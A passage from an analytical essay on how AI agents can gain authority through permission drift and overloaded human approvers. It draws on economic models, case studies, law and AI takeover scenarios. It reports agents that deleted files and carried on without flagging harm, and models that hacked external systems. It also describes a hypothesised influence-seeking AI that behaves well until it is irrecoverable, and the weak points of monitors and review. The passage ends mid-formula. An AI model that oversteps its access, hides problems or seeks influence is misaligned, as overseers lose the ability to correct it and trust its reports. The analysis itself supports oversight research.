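Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at what happens when such controls fail. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from issues filed on GitHub. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's output.

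Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both problems. One uninformative prompt asked for permission to run a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it let any code in the script run.

These numbers count reports and don't measure the risk of any particular setting. People are more likely to write about a lost project than about a prompt that worked, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not demonstrably caused harm. The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed. This similarity doesn't show that working without prompts is as safe as working with them, because the reports cover 13 products over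 two years and neither percentage accounts for how risky the work was.

Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. The reports are consistent with this, but users may turn prompts off for reasons other than fatigue. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

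The reports also provide evidence on whether users can step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. In 68% of the cases where the report showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so users often could not rely on it to mention a problem. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but too late to prevent it by stepping in. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully reverse the damage. Some users lost files they had not backed up, and others had passwords or keys leaked.

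## When an organisation's approver no longer decides

Many rules require a particular person to approve a decision before it takes effect. A doctor at an insurance company signs the refusal of a medical claim, an official signs a benefits decision, and a programmer approves a colleague's code before customers run it. The organisation decides how many cases these people get, how long they have for each and what they see on the screen. It can therefore make their approval a formality even if they stay careful and attentive.

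### How a signature outlasts the judgement behind it

Suppose the support agent now handles so many complaints that the company expects the manager to clear 400 refund requests in a seven-hour day. That leaves 63 seconds for each. If she needs five minutes to read a ticket and check the order, she can properly judge at most 84 a day, so she can meet the target only by approving most requests almost unread. Refusing also takes longer than approving, because she has to write a reason.

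Her screen may show only the agent's summary, such as "lamp arrived broken, bought 12 days ago, refund $80". She can check that the refund fits the summary, but she can't see what the customer wrote. If the agent has misread the date of purchase, the summary will repeat the mistake and the refund will look correct.

She may also get into more trouble for overruling the agent than for agreeing with it. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, F the cost to her of following a wrong one, and O the cost to her of overruling a right one. She gains from overruling when pF > (1 − p)O, which means

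p > O/(O + F)

If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can say that everyone follows the system, but if she overrules a right one, the customer complains and she alone is blamed. Suppose O is therefore three times F. She will then overrule the agent only when she thinks it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. If a wrong approval costs the company $900 and a wrong refusal costs it $100, the company gains on average from a refusal whenever the agent is more than 10% likely to be wrong. Between 10% and 75%, she would approve requests that the company would be better off refusing, even if she had plenty of time to read them.

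### A model of real authority

Aghion and Tirole describe the loss of control with a simple model. A principal (the boss) and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. The principal finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort.

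If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, although she keeps the formal right to overrule him.

Now suppose her caseload rises and E falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while e stays at 0.9.

| Who knows what the projects are worth | Probability | When E = 0.6 | When E = 0.1 |
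|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, so she decides | E | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Only the subordinate, so he decides in effect | (1 − E)e | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Neither, so nothing happens | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The subordinate's share more than doubles, from 0.36 to 0.81, although no rule has changed and she still signs everything.

How much she loses from this depends on how closely their interests match. Let B be the value to her of her own favourite project, and αB the average value to her of his. Her expected benefit, before subtracting her effort, is B[E + (1 − E)eα]. If α is 0.9, the fall in E reduces this from 0.92B to 0.83B, a loss of about 10%. If α is 0.5, the same shift in authority reduces it from 0.78B to about 0.51B, a loss of 35%.

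The model also explains why E falls when the caseload grows. Suppose the principal supervises m identical subordinates and her cost depends on her total effort, mE. She keeps investigating until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

where g′ is the cost of the next unit of effort. The left side doesn't contain m. If e stays the same, her total effort mE must stay the same too, and each subordinate gets a smaller slice of it. Six times the caseload therefore takes E from 0.6 to exactly 0.1.

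A more capable subordinate also gets less supervision. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the left side from 0.6B to 0.28B, so the principal gains less than half as much from looking into a case herself. In a version of the model where waiting costs money, she also spends less time investigating when the decision is more urgent, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking.

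### Where an AI system fits the model

The manager with the refund queue fits the role of the principal in the model well. She can refuse any request, she usually knows less about the ticket than the agent does, and she has a fixed amount of attention to divide. The formula for E would be the same whether the proposals came from a junior employee or from software.

The subordinate's side of the model fits less well, because the model assumes that a subordinate who has found nothing out admits it and recommends doing nothing. An AI system may propose something anyway, and a manager who can't tell the difference will approve it. She would then approve the system's proposals in all of the 90% of cases she doesn't investigate, and in 9% of all cases she would approve a proposal based on no information.

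Human subordinates also work harder when their manager interferes less, since their ideas are more likely to survive. The example leaves this effect out by holding e at 0.9. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company should always overload its managers somewhat, because the extra initiative from subordinates makes up for some of the lost control. Software doesn't work harder when the manager stops reading, so a company that overloads her loses control without gaining initiative, though it spends less on managers.

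The principal's willingness to approve blindly also depends on the proposals benefiting her on average. She has some idea whether a long-standing employee's proposals do. An AI system might share her interests almost perfectly in cases about broken lamps but propose something harmful when a fraudster writes in, and she could learn little about the fraud cases from the average.

The approver in a large organisation is seldom the principal. The company bears most of the loss from a bad decision, so the approver may investigate less than the model predicts.

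### Cigna's claim denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an extreme case at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX to reject over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

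That comes to 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One of them rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. At ten minutes per claim, that would have taken her about ten years of full-time work.

PXDX was far simpler than a language model. Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it would cover for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the software marked it for rejection, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

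The savings depended on quick signatures. A former executive who helped to set up the system said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them, because properly rejecting one could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. If a real review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost more than rejecting them saved. Approving rejections without a real review made it profitable to reject claims that Cigna had previously paid.

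Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna health plan members later sued in California, alleging that the company had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

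ProPublica's account suggests that someone at Cigna decided that doctors would sign without reading. A former executive said that the people behind the system worried about a legal grey zone and asked the company's lawyers, who approved it. The case shows that a required signature can remain in place for over a decade while the signers exercise almost no judgement, but it doesn't show that an organisation can reach that point by accident.

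### Code review after a productivity target

A software company's experience with language models is closer to drift. Engineers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before someone merges them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers used Cursor and later mainly Claude Code.

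The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026. Because the company also grew, the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Together with the growth in volume, these percentages roughly indicate where the extra work went.

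| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. As He and colleagues report, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts a similar pattern, in which a fixed amount of attention is spread over more cases.

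A silent approval isn't always a rubber stamp, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. Automated reviewers also checked about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, which means that many changes no person reviewed were still checked automatically.

The company chose part of this when, late in the period, it began letting an automated system review and approve some pull requests. But the target covered only output, and human review had already declined under the load.

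#### What steady merge and revert rates can mean

The company's quality measures hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. A reader could easily take these figures as evidence that the reviewers were still doing their job.

The merge rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, because, like the approval rate for prompts, it can be high either way. The rate fell from 91% to 85%. Reviewers may have refused more changes, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because an AI tool made them easy to produce.

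Reverts happen later and are slightly more informative, but a developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a problem. The revert rate is therefore the share of changes that have a defect, times the share of defective changes that review misses, times the share of those missed changes that someone later notices and undoes. In the made-up figures below, very different situations have the same revert rate.

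| Situation | Changes with a defect | Defects that review catches | Missed defects that someone reverts | Revert rate | Changes with a defect left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound review | 5% | 60% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Nominal review of better code | 2.5% | 20% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Nominal review, fewer people understand the code | 5% | 20% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

In the second row, reviewers have stopped checking, but this does little harm because the AI tools write better code. In the third row, three times as many changes leave a defect in the product, and people who didn't read the code when it came in are slower to find what is wrong with it.

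He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that followed soon after a merge. Developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which counts somewhat against the third row. But the researchers could not check whether a fix changed the same files as the AI-written code, and they acknowledge that none of their measures captures incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. To find out which row applies, the company could plant known defects and count how many the reviewers find, as Anthropic did with its swapped command.

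#### Whether reviewers trust AI-written code too much

The evidence points more towards workload than trust in the AI tools as the reason reviewers stopped reading. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. Human review became less common over time, but not especially for AI-written code.

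Studies of public repositories report similar results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that pull requests from four of them received more comments on average than those from people, although developers merged the agents' work faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. It also describes a less reassuring study, in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review and people often steered the agent instead of judging its code independently. Some of the extra comments may therefore be instructions to the agent.

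*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

The rate was much lower for what the study calls "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once and so can produce the most code. People reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference predates the agents.

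### How the law treats a nominal approver

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, it disclosed only the broad method. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

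The court disagreed. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", which in Aghion and Tirole's terms is real authority, and producing it already counted as an automated decision. The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA could escape the rules, and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

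The judgment doesn't settle what happens when the software and the approver belong to the same organisation. The court stressed that three parties were involved. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court also relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores. A company whose staff nearly always follow a system's advice could argue that the advice is nearly always good, and a court would then need evidence of what staff do when the advice is bad.

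When Article 22 does apply, the organisation needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent, and must provide safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. If that human has a minute per case and sees only the system's summary, the safeguard has the same weakness as the original approval.

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

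These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time per case. A provider could build a system with a clear display and a working stop button, and a customer could still give one employee 400 cases a day. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide systems and those that use them. They conclude that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Mitchell and colleagues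 likewise write that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do, but hardly address whether they realistically can.

### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm when the oversight doesn't work. He compared what 41 such policies expect of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give governments false confidence to adopt faulty algorithms.

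Suppose a city refuses to let software cut people's housing benefit on its own because the software makes too many mistakes. The vendor then requires an official to approve each cut, which persuades the city to buy the system. If the official catches few of the mistakes, residents are nearly as badly off as if the software had made the cuts alone.

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who has seen this attitude in practice and says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. That is one practitioner's impression. The strength of Green's argument in a given case depends on what would have happened without the rule. If the city would have bought the software anyway and run it without an official, even weak oversight is an improvement.

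*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how the official can be blamed when an automated system fails. It compares people who oversee such systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

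In the earlier formula, this kind of blame raises F, what an approver loses by following a wrong recommendation, so it should make her more willing to overrule. But the blame comes rarely and long after the decision, while she has a target to meet every day. She also needs time and information to tell which recommendations are wrong. Without them, the threat of blame can only make her refuse at random or hope that nothing goes wrong.

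### What a nominal approver is still good for

Even an approver who reads almost nothing may be worth keeping, because her signature identifies someone who has to answer for the decision. The lawsuit against Cigna rests on rules that require a proper review. If the law had let software reject claims on its own, the plaintiffs could not have called the review a sham. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

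This kind of accountability works best when it extends to whoever set the caseload. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should depend on real authority, so that directors or parent companies who oversee fewer activities bear more of it. The same reasoning would excuse an approver with 400 cases a day. It would also reward her company for overloading her, unless the company took on her liability.

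The approver also gives the company a point at which it can step in. If the company finds that the support agent has started to pay fraudsters, it can tell the manager to read every refund above $50 starting that afternoon, without rebuilding the software or taking back any formal right. Aghion and Tirole compare prior approval with an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the boss can stop the project later at a cost. The boss then steps in only when the harm exceeds that cost. Refusing a refund before it goes out costs almost nothing, but the company may be unable to recover the money afterwards.

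How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices that they need to step in, and whether the approver can still judge the cases when asked. One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so it could assume that around 285,000 of the 300,000 rejections would stand without outside review.

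## Whether drift alone can give AI systems substantial authority

Leftover permissions, trials that never end, requests approved unread and overloaded approvers can each give an AI agent a little more authority than anyone intended. Whether they could add up to substantial authority depends on how they combine, what stops them, and how much authority counts as substantial.

### The argument in steps

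1. Permissions grow, because people add them more readily than they remove them.
2. Scrutiny falls, because people have a limited amount of attention and the agent sends them more and more to approve.
3. Reliance makes withdrawal costly, because other work comes to depend on the agent.
4. Grants combine, so the agent can do things that nobody considered when making any one grant.
5. Nobody with the right to decide reviews the whole arrangement, or they review it only once withdrawal has become too costly.
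6. Therefore, an agent can come to hold a large amount of authority although nobody chose the total.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Surplus permissions are well documented, though mostly for ordinary software and employees. Scrutiny fell in several experiments and in one company's code reviews. The evidence for the effect of reliance consists of a few cases and reasoning about costs. The claim that nobody reviews the system's authority as a whole is the least tested, because a company that never holds such a review leaves no record of its absence.

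The conclusion is only that drift can produce this result. One company in which every step held would be enough to establish that. Showing that it is common would require knowing how often all the steps occur together, which nobody has measured.

### How the steps reinforce one another

More permissions let the support agent propose more kinds of action, so its manager gets more approval requests. She tires of them and saves rules that approve actions automatically. The agent then works faster, and other teams find new uses for it and ask for it to have more permissions.

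People can also use a record of approvals to justify giving an agent more access. If the manager has approved 2,000 refunds in a row, the head of support may let the agent issue larger ones without asking. But if the manager stopped reading after the first 200, the other 1,800 approvals are hardly evidence that the agent was right. Managers who check less carefully reject fewer requests, and people then use the cleaner record to justify even less checking.

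Loops like these don't have to run away. Suppose that ten new permissions lead people, through all these effects, to grant another 10k, which lead to another 10k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total comes to

10/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the original 10 become 20, and if k is 0.9, they become 100. If k is 1 or more, growth continues until something else stops it. Nobody has measured k for a real company, so we don't know how much the loops amplify drift.

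#### Careless approvals as training signals

Mitchell and colleagues propose a loop that runs through the model's training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer treats that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it to. Reviewers then see even less that would make them stop and think.

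The direction of the effect depends on how many reviewers are careless. In a made-up example, an agent can describe a risky plan fully or gloss over the risk. All reviewers approve the full description 90% of the time. Alert reviewers approve the glossy version only 60% of the time, because they ask what it leaves out, but tired reviewers approve it 98% of the time. If a fraction x of the reviewers are tired, the glossy version wins more approvals when

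0.60(1 − x) + 0.98x > 0.90

This happens once x exceeds about 79%. Below that, training on approvals would still reward the full description.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't document a product in which it has occurred. If it did occur, it could spread further than the others, because the developer may supply the same model to thousands of customers. A company can reset its own agent's permissions, but it can't undo what training has done to the model.

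### Drift in organisations

The idea that an organisation can drift into danger through ordinary work is older than AI agents. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that pressure to cut costs moved organisations steadily towards several major accidents, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. He rejects the explanation that these accidents came from a coincidence of independent errors.

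Rasmussen pictures work as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, more work than staff can accept, and unacceptable performance, beyond which an accident may follow. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the organisation towards an accident. Because people constantly vary how they do their jobs, they have many chances to find shortcuts.

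One of Rasmussen's examples is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in charge of ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers and schedules each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could see the whole system. Several layers of protection can hide the problem, because nothing visibly goes wrong when one layer fails and the others hold. Rasmussen therefore expects such defences to decay over time when cost pressure dominates.

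The support agent's company could weaken its defences in the same way, with each team relying on a check that another has relaxed. The security team grants a broad role because the manager approves each refund. The manager skims the requests because the payment system has a limit. The payments team raises the limit because it believes the manager reads everything.

New safeguards may not help as much as a company expects. Rasmussen warns that people tend to use up an added safety margin, citing radar and anti-lock brakes. A company that adds an automated reviewer might then give its agents more access.

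*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which these pressures are enough to reproduce the drift, but that doesn't show how often real organisations drift. Rasmussen reasoned backwards from accidents, so his examples leave out companies that noticed the drift and corrected it.

His theory also explains how an organisation loses control, but not how something else gains it. Unlike a ferry whose crew skips a check, an AI agent gains influence when its manager skips one, because its proposals then take effect without her judgement.

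### Drift in whole societies

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways a whole society could lose control. In one, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, the police might reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints, without reducing crime. People correct such problems for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. Christiano thinks there may be no particular moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

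In the other, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They would behave well at first, because systems that are useful and look harmless get more influence. They would stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Leaders might then find they have only "nominal authority" over an automated army or bureaucracy, much like the manager who signs refunds she hasn't judged.

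Permission drift could help create the conditions in this story, but it doesn't explain why a system would seek influence. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds it very plausible that this would happen by default, but one reason for reassurance he gives is that developers modify models gradually. A model might therefore already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for training to reward influence-seeking.

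Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over key societal systems to the point of existential catastrophe. This would require neither hostile AI nor any single transformative advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic needs.

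That path could occur even if every company perfectly controlled its agents' permissions. An agent could also build up far too much access at a company that never dismissed anyone. Evidence about permissions and approvals therefore supports only part of the wider claim about society.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-focused critique of the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less for a single company, because the support agent could gain too much authority with today's models if people kept adding permissions and stopped reading its requests. But even if this happened at many companies, society would still be far from losing control, and anyone who claims that one leads to the other has to explain the steps in between.

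### What "no single decision" can mean

When people say that nobody decided to give an AI system its authority, they may mean any of the following:

- Nobody decided anything.
- Many people decided small things, and nobody decided on the total.
- Someone approved the total after it was already in place.

Cases in which nobody decided anything are rare. Amazon widened a ready-made policy by mistake, but someone there had chosen to edit it. Someone had also issued the SpyCloud token that stayed in place after it had served its purpose.

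Most of the evidence points to many small decisions. Users save allow-rules one at a time, administrators add roles to close tickets, and reviewers approve individual code changes. Some of these acts involve very little deciding. Rasmussen found it very difficult to identify separate decisions in familiar work, because people choose by habit and use only the information they need to tell the options apart. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" in the middle of a task is probably choosing the same way.

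In some of the larger cases, approval came after the fact. The US government's 27-month agreement for ChatGPT, for example, followed a year of almost free use. Such an approval is a real decision only if refusal was still possible. Suppose the head of support reads the full list of the agent's powers, but the staff who used to handle refunds have left and the company has no plan in case she refuses. By signing, she would do little more than acknowledge that the agent already has those powers.

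### When authority counts as substantial

If any influence at all counted as substantial, the argument would succeed trivially. Three measures give the word some content:

- how many irreversible actions the AI system can take without a person reviewing them first
- what share of the important decisions it makes in effect, because nobody exercises independent judgement over them
- how long it would take to withdraw its authority, and what that would cost.

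A system can score high on one measure and low on the others. A spam filter decides nearly alone which messages employees see, but the company can recover a lost message and switch off the filter within minutes. An agent would have substantial authority if it could delete the company's backups, made most of the decisions about them, and had replaced everyone who knew how to restore them.

#### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

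Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The figures use a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one step below full autonomy, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude has not reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

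The 26% is an approximate figure from a prototype index. Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, for a total of at least 21,000 blocks. Another system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those go to people.

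Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so this system sends people about one in every one to two million. Staff also supervise agents directly, but they can't be reading most actions before they run. The published figures don't show how many of those actions were irreversible. The low rate of blocking doesn't show that the actions were safe, since a monitor that misses dangerous actions would also block few.

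**Share of decisions.** The 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much it decides. If supervisors exercised real judgement over 60% of that work, Claude would in effect decide about 10% of the total. If they did so for only 14%, the share would be about 22%. The 60% and 14% come from the experiments on approval prompts, and nobody has measured the real rates at Anthropic. People may also approve some of the work in which Claude only "collaborates" without exercising real judgement, which would raise Claude's share.

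People apparently still make the decisions that matter most, though. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was told research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone.

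Anthropic runs its own models, so it could presumably withdraw its agents quickly, but it would lose a great deal of output. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, and each engineer now adds over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, takes these figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing.

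The volume of code probably exaggerates the dependence. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic lost only that part, its pace would fall as follows:

| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without the AI speed-up | Fall |
|---|---|---|
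| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% |

A 40% fall would hurt a company racing its competitors, but it is far smaller than the 98% fall that the code figures suggest. METR stresses that its estimates are very uncertain. Outsiders can't check them because Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report.

By these measures, Claude's role in the company's work is large and would be hard to withdraw, though people seem to keep control of the most important choices. But this is poor evidence for drift, because Anthropic chose the direction openly. In its filing, it presents using each Claude version to build the next as a competitive strength. Employees may well have made thousands of small choices about which tasks to hand over, and the company published its index only after the share had reached 26%, but its leaders wanted Claude's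 overall role to grow.

Human review may still hold back some of that growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. If staff approved everything unread, review would hardly delay anything. But a bottleneck puts pressure on the company to relax review, as happened at the software company that set out to double its engineers' output.

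### Objections

#### Someone can always revoke the access

If an administrator can remove an agent's authority by deleting a role, the agent doesn't have power the way an army or a government does. It can't resist, and the company keeps the final say. That is a good reason not to call every over-permissioned agent a threat to human control.

But withdrawal prevents harm only if people manage it in time. They have to notice the problem, decide what to do, and remove the access before the agent finishes the harmful action:

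time to notice + time to decide + time to remove < time until the harm is done

Deleting a role may take two minutes, but if nobody notices for three days that the support agent is paying a fraudster, the money is probably gone. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 1.3 million an hour. Nearly all were presumably harmless, but a problem that went unnoticed for an hour could spread widely.

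The company may also be unwilling to use its right to revoke once other processes depend on the agent. Revocability therefore limits what an agent can gain through drift, but the limit weakens as reliance grows.

#### The permissions are scattered over many companies

A thousand companies might each give an agent too much access, but the agents work for different employers on different tasks, such as processing refunds or scheduling deliveries. Adding up their permissions would therefore give a misleading impression of how much AI systems control.

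The comparison works less well if most of the agents run on the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If they fail independently, an average of ten fail each week, and there is almost no chance that 50 will fail in the same week. But if they all share a fault, and each week there is a 1% chance that some event triggers it, then usually none of them fail, and about once every two years all 1,000 fail together. The average is still ten a week, but 1,000 serious failures at once could be a national emergency.

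Copies of one model can share a fault without sharing an aim, because they receive different instructions and may have no way to communicate. Their separate permissions would serve a common purpose only if the model had a tendency that appeared in every copy and led them all in the same direction. In that case, the combined access of all the copies would matter more than the access of each company's agent. A company that reviews only its own agents can't see that combined access.

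#### Large transfers are usually announced

In most large cases so far, someone made an important decision publicly, or at least on record. A technology chief set a target for merged code. Cigna's lawyers approved its system for rejecting claims, according to a former executive. The US government negotiated its agreement for ChatGPT, and Anthropic announced that an automated reviewer would become the default in Claude Code.

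This objection is largely correct, and it narrows the claim. There is little evidence that any organisation has handed over substantial authority without someone in charge choosing at least part of the change. But the changes that occurred often differed from the ones people chose. For example, the technology chief's target covered only output, but human review declined.

Drift may therefore better explain how a transfer of authority grows beyond what people chose than how it begins. That growth can still matter a great deal. A company might announce that it is automating small refunds and end up with an agent that can also change customer records and deploy code. The announced decision would cover only a small part of the agent's authority.

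#### Accidents and liability lead to corrections

When an agent causes serious harm, its owner has a strong reason to take away some of its access. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay after an incident.

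Accidents are a less reliable correction for agents that cause few of them. The earlier growth model assumed a steady rate of withdrawal. Suppose instead that a company withdraws access only after accidents. People grant g permissions a week, each permission the agent holds leads to an accident with probability λ a week, and after each accident the company removes a fraction c of the N permissions the agent holds. An agent with twice as many permissions has twice as many accidents and loses twice as many permissions each time, so withdrawals average roughly cλN² a week. Growth stops when these match the grants, which gives

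N = √(g/(cλ))

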